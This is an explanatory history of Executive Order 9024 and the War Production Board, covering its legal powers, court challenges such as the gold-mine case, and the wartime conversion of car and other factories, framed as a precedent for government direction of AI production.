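# Executive Order 9024 and the War Production Board as Precedents for Government Direction of AI Production

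## What was the War Production Board, and what did Executive Order 9024 say?

The War Production Board was the civilian agency that directed American industry during the Second World War. President Franklin D. Roosevelt created it on 16 January 1942, forty days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, by signing Executive Order 9024. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the rest of the executive branch. It is binding only within the powers the president has under the Constitution or an act of Congress.

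Roosevelt chose Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, to run the Board. According to *War Production Board* (Purcell, 2021), it directed wartime production worth about $185 billion before closing on 3 November 1945. Advocates and critics of government direction still cite the Board, lately in arguments over artificial intelligence (AI) chips, data centers and models.

### Defense production before the order

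Roosevelt had tried several arrangements before this one, and much of Executive Order 9024 makes sense only as an attempt to fix them. In 1940 he relied on the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense, whose role was to advise. In January 1941, *Executive Order 8629* (Roosevelt, 1941) set up the Office of Production Management. Its four members were the Director General, William Knudsen, who had run General Motors; the Associate Director General, the union leader Sidney Hillman; and the Secretaries of War and the Navy.

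The Office's one real power over private firms was the priority rating, a government mark on an order that obliged the supplier to fill it ahead of lower-rated and unrated orders. Documents of the time often call it a preference rating. A statute of June 1940 allowed such ratings, and Roosevelt let the Office decide when and how to use them. A six-member Priorities Board advised the Office and had to consider the effect on civilians.

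The Office had much less control over the government's own buyers. The Army and Navy placed their own contracts, while the Office could survey what they wanted, coordinate where the large orders went and advise on purchasing plans. Roosevelt also instructed it to use the War and Navy Departments as far as efficiency allowed. Its internal rules, which the online library ibiblio reproduces, required the director of production to cooperate with them. The Office also had no single head, since Knudsen had to run it "in association with" Hillman.

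On 28 August 1941 Roosevelt added a second body, the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, to bring "unity of policy" to the division of materials between defense and civilian users. The Board made policy, and the Office of Production Management carried it out. Nelson was executive director of the Board, whose decisions Knudsen's Office had to follow, but he also worked under Knudsen as the Office's director of priorities. Knudsen was himself a member of the Board. In November Roosevelt gave the Board requisition functions as well.

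As shortages grew, the Senate asked the Office in November 1941 to explain how it was sharing out scarce materials. The answer, the Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942), mostly describes the position on 15 December 1941, eight days after Pearl Harbor. Copper is its main example. The United States consumed 1,002,000 short tons in 1940 and expected a supply of 1,752,000 in 1942, more than it had ever used in a year. Yet if orders rated A-1 to A-10, the classes for military and essential production, kept taking copper at the November 1941 rate, they would absorb 1,708,000 tons. That would leave 44,000 tons for everyone else, about 96 percent less than the country had used in 1940. The Office noted that the A ratings also covered machine tools and some civilian health needs, so the figure overstates the civilian loss. The same calculation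 for nickel gave a shortfall of 86 percent. The Office gave no estimate for rubber because the war in the Pacific had made its earlier figures useless.

Under such pressure, the Office conceded that ratings could no longer control the flow of scarce materials in every case. It wanted to rely more on allocation, in which the government decides how much of a scarce material or facility each user may have, whereas a rating sets only a user's place in the queue. But allocation needs far more information, and although the country was at war, its central production agency did not yet have a full account of what its own armed forces needed. The Office was still collecting the information, company by company for industry and in detailed totals for the Army, the Navy and the allies.

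The report also recommends many changes to military buying, including negotiating contracts where that would help a firm adapt to war work, relaxing specifications where quality allowed, and spreading purchases among many small firms. These proposals were sensible, but under the order of January 1941 the Office could only advise the departments that would have to adopt them.

Pearl Harbor made this arrangement hard to defend. Harry Truman's Senate committee, which had been investigating the defense program since the previous March, sharply criticized the Office in January 1942, and calls for a single person in charge had been growing for months. The Bureau of the Budget's later history of the war administration, also at ibiblio, says that none of the agencies in the series "gave general satisfaction or was entirely adequate". That judgment covers the War Production Board as well as its two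 predecessors, so it is weak evidence that putting one man in charge solved the problem, and better evidence that few people thought the old arrangement could continue.

### The order, clause by clause

Executive Order 9024 was published in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 17 January 1942, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Orders Disposition Tables*. *Emergency War Agencies*, ibiblio's copy of part of the United States Government Manual for 1945, reproduces the order's central paragraph word for word and summarizes the main clauses that follow it.

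The order began by listing the board's members: a chairman appointed by the president, the Secretaries of War and the Navy, Knudsen and Hillman, the officials in charge of economic warfare, price control and federal lending, and a presidential assistant who supervised Lend-Lease, the program of arms aid to allies. Nearly all of these men had sat on the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board.

Paragraph 2 of Executive Order 9024 assigned every duty to the chairman of the War Production Board, who was to act "with the advice and assistance of the members of the Board". The members were legally only advisers and had no vote that could bind him.

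The chairman's first duty was to "exercise general direction over the war procurement and production program". The next, more specific clause put him in charge of the "policies, plans, procedures, and methods" of federal departments and agencies in war procurement and production, including "purchasing, contracting, specifications, and construction". The Office of Production Management had only been able to make recommendations on most of these subjects.

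The same clause extended his authority to "conversion, requisitioning, plant expansion, and the financing thereof". Conversion means switching a factory from civilian goods to war goods. Requisitioning means the government takes property by compulsion and pays for it. Plant expansion covered new factories and additions to old ones, and by including financing, Roosevelt also gave the chairman authority over who would pay for them. The chairman could issue whatever directives on these matters he "may deem necessary or appropriate".

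This clause governs the conduct of federal departments. It did not require a car maker, for example, to act on a directive about Army purchasing policy. The chairman's power over private firms came mainly from the next duty on the list, which gave him the authority over priorities and allocations that Roosevelt had given the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board in August 1941. That authority rested on acts of Congress.

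Roosevelt also had the chairman supervise the Office of Production Management, which still existed on 16 January, and reorganize it as he saw fit. Finally, the chairman was to report to the president from time to time on the progress of war production and "perform such other duties as the President may direct".

The order required federal departments and agencies to comply with the policies, plans, methods and procedures determined by the chairman, Donald Nelson. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, a joint body through which the two services coordinated their industrial planning, had to report to the president through him. This formally put military buying under a civilian, though in practice the Army kept strong control of its own procurement. The departments continued to make the contracts, under rules that Nelson set.

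In the remaining clauses, Roosevelt abolished the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board and moved its staff, records and property to the new agency. He also amended six earlier executive orders, on subjects ranging from requisition to spreading defense contracts among more firms. The new order superseded any earlier provision that conflicted with it.

### What Executive Order 9040 added

The Office of Production Management survived for eight days after the Board was created. *War Production*, a New Zealand newspaper item of 21 January preserved by Papers Past, reported that the Office would go, that control would pass to Nelson, and that Nelson had named the conversion of industry among the Board's aims. On 24 January Roosevelt (1942), in *Executive Order 9040*, abolished the Office and transferred its staff, property and funds to the Board.

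The new order also gave the chairman all the powers of the Office of Production Management and the requisition functions that the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board had received in November 1941. It further let him exercise the president's authority under section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916, which allowed the government to place compulsory orders with manufacturers.

Two short provisions in paragraph 3 mattered as much as these. The chairman could exercise his powers through any officials or agencies he chose, and the order said "his decisions shall be final". The second provision settled the old question of who had the last word. A Secretary of War who disliked a ruling could not appeal to a majority of the board's members, though he could still go to the president, who had appointed the chairman and could remove him.

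The chairman's staff acted on his authority, since no one person could rate orders for a whole economy. By 1945 the chairman had nine vice chairmen, and under them were industry divisions that each dealt with the manufacturers in one trade and estimated what materials they needed. Regional offices issued priority certificates. Nelson also set up a Planning Committee without operating duties. According to the account that the War Production Board printed with its minutes, the committee's task was to supply him with plans and policy recommendations.

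Knudsen and Hillman had lost the posts that gave them their seats, so Roosevelt rewrote the membership clause. The new clause gave seats to the lieutenant general in charge of War Department production, now Knudsen, and to the director of the Board's Labor Division, now Hillman.

Later changes added members but did not strengthen the Board. *Executive Order 9335* (Roosevelt, 1943) added the heads of three other war agencies, for manpower, transportation and petroleum. The 1945 manual instead credits that order with adding the Secretary of Agriculture, which must be a mistake, as the order does not mention him. His seat probably came from Executive Order 9280 of December 1942, which the Office of the Federal Register lists among the amendments to Executive Order 9024. The War Food Administrator joined in June 1943 and the Director of Contract Settlement in December 1944.

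On 7 April 1942, Executive Order 9125 expanded the chairman's powers again by delegating to him the president's authority over priorities and allocation under the new Second War Powers Act.

### How the Board ended

Executive Order 9638, which President Truman signed on 4 October 1945, ended the Board but kept its powers. The order, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*, transferred the Board's functions, records and funds, and the staff below its members, to a new Civilian Production Administration under a single administrator. The Board's existing regulations stayed in force unless changed. Truman gave the powers a new purpose, a "swift and orderly transition" to peacetime production free of wartime controls. The administrator could still limit the manufacture of goods for which materials were short,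 prevent hoarding, grant priority to break bottlenecks and allocate materials for low-priced products.

The controls therefore outlasted the agency. An order of April 1947 transferred most of what remained to the Secretary of Commerce and withdrew the power to place compulsory orders under the 1916 act, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense, Appendix*.

The main dates are these:

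- **7 January 1941:** Roosevelt sets up the Office of Production Management.
- **28 August 1941:** He adds the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board.
- **7 December 1941:** Japan attacks Pearl Harbor.
- **16 January 1942:** Roosevelt signs Executive Order 9024, and the War Production Board replaces the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board.
- **24 January 1942:** Executive Order 9040 abolishes the Office of Production Management and makes the chairman's decisions final.
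- **8 July 1942:** Nelson announces a reorganization. The Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942), a government weekly, reports that the work of cutting civilian output and expanding war plants is about over.
- **November 1942:** The Board adopts the Controlled Materials Plan, its system for dividing steel, copper and aluminum among users each quarter.
- **May 1943:** Roosevelt creates the Office of War Mobilization to coordinate the war agencies and gives the Board's chairman a seat on its advisory committee.
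- **1944:** J. A. Krug succeeds Nelson. In September the Board approves nearly unrestricted civilian production once Germany falls, then tightens controls again when fighting in the following months raises military needs.
- **18 August 1945:** Truman tells agencies to remove production and other controls as fast as the stability of the economy allows, in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9599*.
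- **4 October 1945:** Truman signs Executive Order 9638.
- **3 November 1945:** The Board ceases to exist at the close of business.

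## What law gave the Board's orders their force?

An act of Congress required private companies to obey the Board when it ordered them to stop producing something or to fill one customer's order ahead of another's. Roosevelt's executive orders, by contrast, bound federal departments.

The Board cited its legal authority at the end of its orders. The Federal Register (1943) for 1 January includes an order on electric fuses, in the version that Ernest Kanzler, the Board's Director General for Operations, had issued the day before. Kanzler barred manufacturers from using copper in a fuse except to conduct current, and from selling most new fuses without a high priority rating. The citations below the text list two general regulations, then Executive Orders 9024, 9040 and 9125, and then section 2(a) of Public Law 671, "as amended by Pub. Laws 89 and 507". Kanzler's orders of the same day on goatskins,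 sole leather and petroleum end with the same citations.

The three executive orders gave Nelson authority from the president, which he could delegate to officials such as Kanzler. Only Executive Order 9125 delegated the powers Congress had granted in March 1942. In the preamble to Executive Order 9040, Roosevelt cited only "the Constitution and the statutes", without naming an act. The most relevant act was probably the *First War Powers Act, 1941*, in which Congress, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, let him redistribute functions among executive agencies. That power helped him build the Board but gave it no authority over a fuse maker, for which Kanzler needed section 2(a).

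### Section 2(a), in three versions

Congress put the priority power in a passage about Navy contracting in Public Law 671, the act of 28 June 1940 "to expedite national defense". The clause let the president give Army and Navy deliveries priority over deliveries to private customers or for export. An early set of priority rules, which the National Defense Advisory Commission published in its bulletin at the start of 1941, was already based on this clause.

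The clause did not cover orders from Britain or other friendly governments, and it gave the president no power to divide up a scarce material. Congress dealt with both in Public Law 89, the act of 31 May 1941. The full title of U.S. Congress' *Defense contracts* (1941) describes the aim as extending the power "to establish priorities and allocate material". The country was still at peace, and the Senate adopted the final text by only 35 votes to 25 (Voteview, *77th Congress > Senate > Vote 39*, 1941). The government's weekly bulletin, the Office for Emergency Management's *Defense*, reported that the act supplied "statutory authority for priority orders". Officials had been issuing such orders for months, so the remark suggests that some of the earlier ones had a weak legal basis.

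Public Law 507, the Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942, replaced section 2(a) with a much longer text that became the legal basis for most of what the Board did to private firms. The act kept the priority for Army and Navy orders and extended it to orders for countries receiving Lend-Lease aid, any other order the president thought necessary to promote defense, and the subcontracts needed to fill any of these (U.S. Congress, 1942). The president could also rank these orders against one another, which made a graded scale of ratings possible.

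A rating is weak if a company can turn down the order, so Congress let the president "require acceptance of and performance under such contracts" in preference to others. A manufacturer could not decline a defense order in favor of his regular customers.

The allocation power went further than the priorities power because it did not depend on a defense order. Once the president was satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage of any material or facility, he could allocate it "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. A shortage for private buyers or for export was enough. The title of the 1941 act mentions only material, but the 1942 text also covers facilities, which brought in plants and machinery. Congress later used the same two powers, priorities and allocations, in Title I of the Defense Production Act (U.S. Congress, 1950).

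Limitation orders, the Board's bans and cuts on civilian goods, also rested on the allocation clause. Kanzler's fuse order opens with a finding, worded almost like the statute, that defense requirements have "created a shortage in the supply of copper, zinc, iron, steel and other materials". The legal argument was that the Board needed no general power to close an industry if it could forbid the use of scarce copper in that industry's products. This argument could extend to almost any industry, since almost every factory uses some scarce material. The mine owners later challenged it in court.

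Congress also protected companies that obeyed. A firm that put a defense order first might break a contract with a civilian customer, who could then sue. Under the 1942 act, nobody was liable for a default that resulted from compliance, even if a court later held the order invalid. The fuse order accordingly applied "notwithstanding any contract, agreement or preference rating to the contrary". Without this protection, a manufacturer would often have been safer waiting for a court to rule on an order before obeying it.

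### Compulsory orders and requisition

Section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916 allowed the president, in war or when war was imminent, to place an order directly with a manufacturer, who had to accept it and put it ahead of other work. If the manufacturer refused, the government could take over the plant. After March 1942 the chairman's authority under section 120 overlapped a good deal with the compulsory acceptance clause in section 2(a), and ordinary Board orders do not cite section 120.

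The power to requisition property came from separate acts of 1940 and 1941. *War Production in 1944* (Krug, 1945), the chairman's report to the president, gives the two main conditions, which were that the need was immediate and that the government had exhausted other ways of getting the property on fair terms. The 1941 act told the president to set compensation by fair market value, but the Second War Powers Act of 1942 replaced that phrase with the Fifth Amendment's standard of just compensation. A separate title of the Second War Powers Act let the War and Navy Departments and other authorized agencies condemn land for war purposes and take possession as soon as they had filed the court petition.

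Eight other agencies could also requisition property, but they had to follow the chairman's procedures and, except for food, submit each proposal to the Board for review. The Board rejected some proposals as too drastic. In 1944 it made 7 seizures itself, and other agencies made 46 with its approval. Krug's count of seizures covers only those made under the requisition statutes, so it leaves out plants that Roosevelt took over in labor disputes under other authority. The Board also issued about 2,700 orders, regulations and amendments that year.

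Fifty-three seizures is a very small number for a war economy, but it probably understates how much the power mattered. Krug also describes owners of rubber thread, kapok and crawler tractors who sold voluntarily after negotiation. They knew that the Board could take the goods if they refused. The Board mainly used requisition to get idle machinery and stocks of scrap into war work, and it could control what went into a running factory without owning it.

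### Penalties, hearings and appeals

Willfully breaking a Board order was a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Federal courts could also issue injunctions. To find violations, the government could inspect premises, demand records and subpoena witnesses. A witness could not refuse to answer on the ground that the answer would incriminate him, but prosecutors could not then use the matter against him, except to prosecute him for perjury.

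The Board could also impose a sanction, the suspension order, without going to court. The order withdrew a violator's priority assistance or right to scarce materials, usually for a limited time. By June 1943 suspension orders were common enough for the Board to list them as a separate series. Before issuing one, the Board notified the accused firm of the charge and offered a hearing before a compliance commissioner, who was appointed by the chairman and answered only to him. The commissioner found the facts and recommended what to do, and the firm could appeal to a chief compliance commissioner, also appointed by the chairman. According to Krug, the Board acted only where a violation was substantial or willful.

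These hearings did guard against mistakes, but they were hardly independent, because the chairman made the rules and chose the people who judged violations.

A firm that had broken no rule but found an order too harsh could use a different procedure. The fuse and goatskin orders both had an appeal clause. For goatskins, a firm could plead "exceptional and unreasonable hardship", unemployment out of proportion to the skins saved, or disruption to a switch from civilian to defense work. In 1944 the Board's industry divisions received 142,068 appeals. They denied 60,621, settled 12,418 informally, and granted or recommended relief in 69,239. (The outcomes add up to 210 more than the appeals received, presumably because of cases left over from 1943.)

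Almost half of all appeals resulted in relief, but 64,655 of the appeals came from a single order that rationed telephones to consumers. Krug does not say how those turned out, so the figures do not show how often manufacturers won. He does say that the Board became more liberal during most of 1944, as materials became easier to get. Firms could take unresolved cases to a central Appeals Board, which held 512 public hearings that year.

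### Withholding supplies from a violator

Section 2(a) does not mention suspension orders. Congress had specified fines, prison and injunctions, so a firm could argue that officials had invented an extra penalty. L. P. Steuart & Bro., a fuel oil dealer in Washington, D.C., took that argument to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* on 22 May 1944.

Steuart's opponent was the Office of Price Administration, which ran consumer rationing, but the power at stake was the Board's, because the Board had delegated rationing to the agency in a directive of October 1942. Under the fuel oil rules, a dealer could deliver oil to a household only in exchange for coupons, which he then gave to his own supplier. The agency found that Steuart had delivered about 328,000 gallons without coupons (the company's figure was 181,000), obtained large quantities from its supplier without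 giving up coupons, and failed to keep proper records. It barred the firm from receiving oil for resale from 15 January to 31 December 1944. Steuart could continue to serve its 1941–42 customers if it handed over a list of them and gave up its void coupons.

Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, agreed with the dealer that only Congress could set penalties and that an agency could not use a suspension order to punish. But he held that this order was not punishment. Rationing works only if the dealers between the refinery and the household respect the quotas, and a dealer who ignores them is "an inefficient and wasteful conduit". If the president could move raw material from a wasteful factory to an efficient one, Douglas reasoned, he could move fuel oil away from an unreliable dealer. Without that authority, the power to allocate would be "feeble power indeed". Justice Owen Roberts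 dissented without giving reasons.

The distinction between punishing a dealer and protecting a distribution system is narrow, and Steuart must have felt the effect as a penalty either way. But it meant that an agency could not safely use its control of scarce materials for whatever purpose it liked. Douglas wrote that if officials cut a dealer's supply for reasons unrelated to allocation or efficient distribution, "quite different considerations would be presented".

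Steuart did not dispute the findings, the fairness of the hearing, the delegation to the price agency or Congress's constitutional authority to ration in wartime, so the Court decided only what the word "allocate" covered. In *Bowles v. Jacobson*, later in 1944, a federal appeals court went a little further and called a suspension order "a valid and constitutional exercise of the allocation power". Krug took the *Steuart* decision as settling the validity of the Board's own, very similar procedure.

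Congress was less comfortable with suspension orders. When it extended the Second War Powers Act in December 1944, it gave federal district courts exclusive jurisdiction to block or cancel an order if the firm applied within five days, and it delayed each order from taking effect for the same five days. Krug doubted that this gave firms any new right of review, but the delay gave them time to reach a judge before their supplies stopped.

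### The gold mines

Limitation Order L-208, which Kanzler issued on 8 October 1942, was the hardest test of the allocation power. It required operators of "nonessential" gold mines to close down as fast as possible, stop opening new ore within seven days, and stop everything except basic maintenance within 60. Very small mines were exempt. In form, L-208 was an ordinary materials order. Its preamble cited a shortage of critical materials, and its operative clauses barred the mines from using "any material, facility, or equipment" to dig.

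The main purpose of L-208, however, was to move miners from gold to copper. Copper mines were losing skilled men to the draft and to better-paid industries, and the gold mines held the only remaining reserve of experienced miners. The Board had no statutory power to direct workers, so it closed the gold mines, hoping that the miners would move to copper on their own. Some did, but disappointingly few. The Board revoked L-208 on 30 June 1945, after almost two years and nine months.

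The owners sought compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. They argued that L-208 had taken their right to mine. Their first suit failed in the Court of Claims in 1950, and in 1952 Congress waived the time limit for other suits. The court eventually found L-208 arbitrary and held that six companies were entitled to payment. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million.

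On 16 June 1958, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Justice Harold Burton's majority opinion relied heavily on the fact that the government had never occupied the mines, used their equipment, or forced the owners to sell anything. The owners argued that L-208 could not have saved much material because earlier priority orders had already cut them off from new machinery. Burton answered that L-208 also stopped the mines from using up what they had. He wrote that the Board could lawfully consider how its materials orders affected labor, and that it had not drafted any miners. He called the losses "incidental to the Government's lawful regulation". In a footnote citing the 1952 steel seizure case, he added that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction, not compensation.

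Justice John Marshall Harlan thought this put form above substance. L-208, he wrote, was the only wartime order that expressly required a lawful and productive industry to shut down at severe cost. A gold mine has no other use, so the owners had lost all the benefit of their property for as long as the order lasted. The government wanted only for the mines to stop and let their workers go, so occupying them would have achieved no more. Justice Felix Frankfurter also dissented, because he thought the Court of Claims should first decide whether Congress had already promised payment in the 1952 act.

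Harlan's account of what the Board was doing is hard to fault, and the majority itself called the release of miners "a dominating consideration". But his view did not prevail, and the result favored regulation over seizure. The government had to pay for a mine's drills if it requisitioned them but owed nothing if it forbade the owner to use them, at least in a case like this one. The Court did not make that a general rule. Burton wrote that whether a taking has occurred depends on the circumstances of each case, and here they included a world war, a temporary order and officials whose good faith nobody had challenged.

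## How were civilian factories converted to war production?

The War Production Board converted factories by issuing limitation orders that cut or stopped production of civilian goods, withholding the scarce materials used to make them, and steering firms toward war contracts. Other parts of the government paid for most of the new tools and buildings. These steps often overlapped. The Army, for example, was already paying for new munitions plants in 1940, more than a year before the first limitation order on cars.

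According to the Office for Emergency Management's *Conversion* (1942), a booklet for the public, machines and workers that had produced $20 billion worth of goods in 1941 could switch to war work. The target for all war production in 1942 was $40 billion.

### Cutting off the civilian product

The War Production Board used letters to identify types of orders. In its *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942), M orders cover materials, P orders give priority ratings, E orders deal with equipment such as machine tools, and L orders limit production, "especially consumers' durable goods". *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense research institute, counts about 60 limitation orders by the end of 1942, covering nearly 1,000 consumer products.

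Officials usually tightened the limits in stages. The Office of Production Management issued the first car order, L-2, on 13 September 1941 and added to it almost monthly. In October it banned shiny metal trim, and in December it barred deliveries of cars with more than four new tires, which ruled out a new spare. A ban on production came last. *Victory*, the Office for Emergency Management's weekly, reported that by late April 1942 the Board had stopped production of radios, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and more than a hundred other products, and that sewing machine production was to end on 15 June.

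The Board could also end production of an item without banning it, by restricting the materials it was made from. It told makers of noncommercial fishing tackle to stop using metal, plastic and cork after 31 May 1942. Almost all tackle contained one of these, so production would nearly stop, though shops held about a year's supply. Materials orders had the same effect across whole industries. An order of 23 January 1942 prohibited the use of aluminum except for war contracts and a list of specific items, so a maker of aluminum pans could no longer use the metal, whether or not a limitation order covered pans.

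A firm in this position needed war work to stay open. The Board ran Contract Distribution offices in 113 cities, which sent factory owners to Army and Navy buyers and to large contractors looking for suppliers. The offices did not sign contracts themselves. Exhibits of sample parts, some on special trains, let manufacturers see what they might be able to make. Since 1940, Army buyers had also been able to reject the lowest bid and negotiate with the firm that seemed best able to do the job.

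### The car industry before the ban

The car industry was the largest target for conversion. In 1940 it sold about 3.7 million vehicles and employed 516,000 workers. According to Wanek, it used more steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry, yet only 8 percent of its workforce worked on defense production.

Knudsen, who then headed the Office of Production Management, tried negotiation first. On 17 April 1941 he proposed that carmakers cut passenger car output by 20 percent for six months from August. They largely agreed, with Ford, General Motors and Chrysler to cut by 21.5 percent, medium-sized firms by 15 percent, and small firms exempt. The cuts were modest because they were temporary and measured against the record output of the previous twelve months. A rival agency, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, thought them inadequate and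 announced a compulsory 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After much argument, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43 percent for the year from August 1941.

After Pearl Harbor, officials halved the car production quota for January 1942. On 5 January they restored it to the original 204,848 cars, 51 percent below January 1941, so that companies could use up parts they had already made. The same day, Knudsen and Hillman opened talks in Washington with the manufacturers and the unions.

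The Office for Emergency Management set out the government's program for the auto industry in *Victory*. Automakers would stop making civilian passenger cars and light trucks around 31 January, and a joint committee of management and labor would help with conversion. The companies would speed up work on about $4.5 billion of Army and Navy orders they already held, and the services would place another $5 billion with them. Before Pearl Harbor the industry had planned to deliver $2.5 billion of war goods in 1942, but officials now asked for $5 billion to $6 billion.

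Hillman's Labor Division wanted the companies to pool their machines, exchange dies and patterns, and give the simpler jobs to smaller firms so that the big plants could concentrate on aircraft, tanks and guns. Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers had proposed a similar plan before the war. Reuther argued that if the industry pooled its equipment and did not stop to retool for new models, it could make a normal year's cars with half its capacity and build airplanes with the other half.

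In January 1942 Reuther got a seat on the joint committee, whose management members included Edsel Ford and Charles Wilson of General Motors. The committee was to advise on methods, "subject to the determination of OPM", so the government kept the final decision.

The Board took up passenger cars at its first meeting. On 20 January Donald Nelson issued order L-2-g, which prohibited their production from 1 February until further notice. Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942) gives the start date as 2 February, postponed from 15 January after more than 400 car dealers met with a House committee. Those dates probably belong to the separate freeze on car sales, which the Board's list shows running first to 15 January and then to 2 February. Officials planned to store about 130,000 new cars in dealers' buildings for essential needs.

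The ban did not cover heavy and medium trucks, which were a large part of the industry's normal business and useful to the war program. Their makers could build 53,435 in February 1942, about 15 percent more than in February 1941.

### Retooling

The *Conversion* booklet divided the car industry's facilities into three groups. About a quarter were already producing trucks, jeeps and scout cars, which resembled the industry's normal products. Another quarter consisted of highly specialized machinery with no use in war work. The remaining half needed extensive retooling and could not start war production until the plants had added other kinds of machines.

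Mass production was part of the difficulty because a machine that did one operation on one car part very cheaply was often useless for anything else. British car plants had made fewer cars and less standardized models, so they had fewer single-purpose machines and could convert more easily.

Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, were therefore the main bottleneck. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just to make aircraft engines. About 200 small firms, with fewer than 100 employees on average, had supplied most of the country's machine tools in 1940, and by the rearmament boom deliveries took six to twelve months. On 4 February 1942 Ernest Kanzler, who then ran the Board's automotive branch in Detroit, telegraphed every car and truck maker and about 150 of their largest suppliers, asking them to report by 15 February how many machines of 25 critical types they had and what they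 were using them for. The Board's rule was to bring work to idle tools where possible before moving them.

Subcontracting also helped. One motor company with a contract for 20-millimeter guns did only 7 percent of the work in its own plant and gave the rest to smaller firms whose existing machines could make the parts. After Pearl Harbor, the car companies also set up the Automotive Council for War Production, through which they shared patents and production methods they would normally have kept from one another.

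Retooling also left workers idle. Roosevelt asked Congress for "layoff" wages to support them, with benefits planned for up to 26 weeks. The Board's Labor Division supervised training, since an assembly-line worker might need weeks of practice to run a new machine.

The car industry took about six months to move almost all of its work to defense. Wanek reports that its defense work grew by 46 percent in the first two months after the Board stopped car production, and that by July 1942 an estimated 95.1 percent of the industry was on defense production. With civilian cars banned, the industry had little else to do, so the 95.1 percent figure shows how completely the firms had left their old business but is weak evidence of how much they were producing.

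Full production took much longer. Chrysler needed over 7,000 machine tools to make aircraft engines at its Dodge plant in Chicago, and by late 1943 it had only three-quarters of them. Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, said of its work on tanks that "we never once had all of the machine tools" the schedules required.

The finished products included tanks, trucks, aircraft engines, propellers, guns, ammunition and amphibious vehicles. Plants run by the car industry built more than half of American tanks, and according to CSBA's *Arsenal of Democracy*, car manufacturers made almost 90 percent of the bombs dropped from aircraft.

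### Typewriters and smaller firms

The typewriter industry, which had built well over a million machines in 1941, was easier to convert. On 3 February 1942 Board officials met the manufacturers and proposed cutting output of standard models by 20 to 25 percent for three months, and eventually by about 40 percent. Output of portables would fall by about 80 percent. The Office for Emergency Management's weekly listed rifles, pistols, ammunition, fuzes, primers and aircraft instrument parts among the products the companies could make with the freed capacity.

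Some typewriter companies were already making weapon parts on a small scale. The companies worried about meeting the close tolerances that weapons required, but J. S. Knowlson, the Board's Director of Industry Operations, replied that other industries were managing it. Like typewriter parts, these were small metal parts that needed precise work, so the change was smaller than switching from cars to tanks. The Board did not need to close the industry completely, and presumably did not want to, because the wartime government used many typewriters.

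Smaller factories varied even more. A washing-machine company converted much of its plant to make $2 million of bomber parts. It finished retooling in a third of the usual time because 16 local tool shops helped and the city's schools trained workers. A carpet maker found no use for his looms, but the machines in his loom repair shop could rough out gun barrels. Both examples come from the *Conversion* booklet, which was meant to encourage other manufacturers, so they are hardly a fair sample.

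### Who paid

Firms had good reasons to avoid war work while they could still sell to civilians. They might spend heavily on a plant that would be worthless after the war, and the military might change the design or cancel the order. Officials used four main methods to move these risks to the government.

- **Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts.** The government reimbursed a company's approved costs and added a fee that the two had agreed in advance. This suited new weapons, whose final cost nobody knew. Ford, for example, had to absorb 372 changes to the first design of the B-24 bomber, at a cost of 48,000 engineering hours and 290,000 hours of retooling. The company did not earn a larger fee by spending more, but it had little reason to economize, and critics complained of waste. The War Department could later renegotiate contracts to recover excess profits.
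- **Advance payments.** From the summer of 1940 the Army and Navy could pay up to 30 percent of the contract price before delivery, which gave a firm cash for materials and wages.
- **Rapid tax write-offs.** The Second Revenue Act of October 1940 let a company deduct the cost of an approved defense plant from its taxable income over five years, much faster than normal. The company still had to find the money to build, so this helped firms that expected to make a profit in the first place.
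- **Plants that the government owned.** Where a company would not invest, the government could put up the whole sum. Its main vehicle for this was the Defense Plant Corporation, which the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, set up on 22 August 1940. The Defense Plant Corporation paid for buildings and machinery, kept ownership, and leased the plant to a private company to run.

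The Defense Plant Corporation put $1.53 billion into plants for the War Department, including $767 million for projects involving car makers. Outside the car industry, it concentrated on aviation, metals and synthetic rubber. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, the corporation's investments accounted for 96 percent of American synthetic rubber production and 90 percent of magnesium production.

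The Defense Plant Corporation also dealt with the tool shortage. Toolmakers were reluctant to build stock in advance because they feared that customers would cancel. The Corporation ordered tools in bulk, beginning with $235 million in May 1941 and peaking at $1.36 billion in 1942, and kept them in a pool that contractors could draw from as soon as they needed tools.

Over the whole war the government directly financed about two-thirds of roughly $25 billion in new industrial facilities, compared with about a tenth of a much smaller total in 1917–19. By the end of 1941 it had committed $5.9 billion to 738 plant projects, while private firms had committed about $1 billion to 2,730 projects by the end of October. The average government project was about twenty times the size of the average private one.

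### New plants and converted plants

Much of the war production that people remember as factory conversion took place in new plants. In October 1941 the car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new government-funded plants and 38 percent in converted car plants. These plans predate the ban on civilian car production, so they probably understate how much the industry eventually converted. But many of the largest projects were new buildings already under way by then.

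The government chose between converted and new factories largely according to the product. Trucks and jeeps came mostly from converted factories. Tanks and aircraft needed both, because existing plants could make components but were often too small or too lightly built for final assembly. When Knudsen asked Chrysler to mass-produce tanks, he planned to build new plants rather than rely on the company's car factories. The government wanted Chrysler for its engineers, managers and experience of mass production.

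Civilian factories were hard to adapt to making smokeless powder or filling shells, so the Army's Ordnance Department spent about $3 billion on more than 60 new ammunition factories through 1942. It hired private companies such as Quaker Oats and Procter and Gamble to run some of them, though almost none of these companies had made munitions before. Shell-loading plants took nine months to build on average. Converted factories supplied many of the metal parts, so a single bomb could depend on both new and converted plants.

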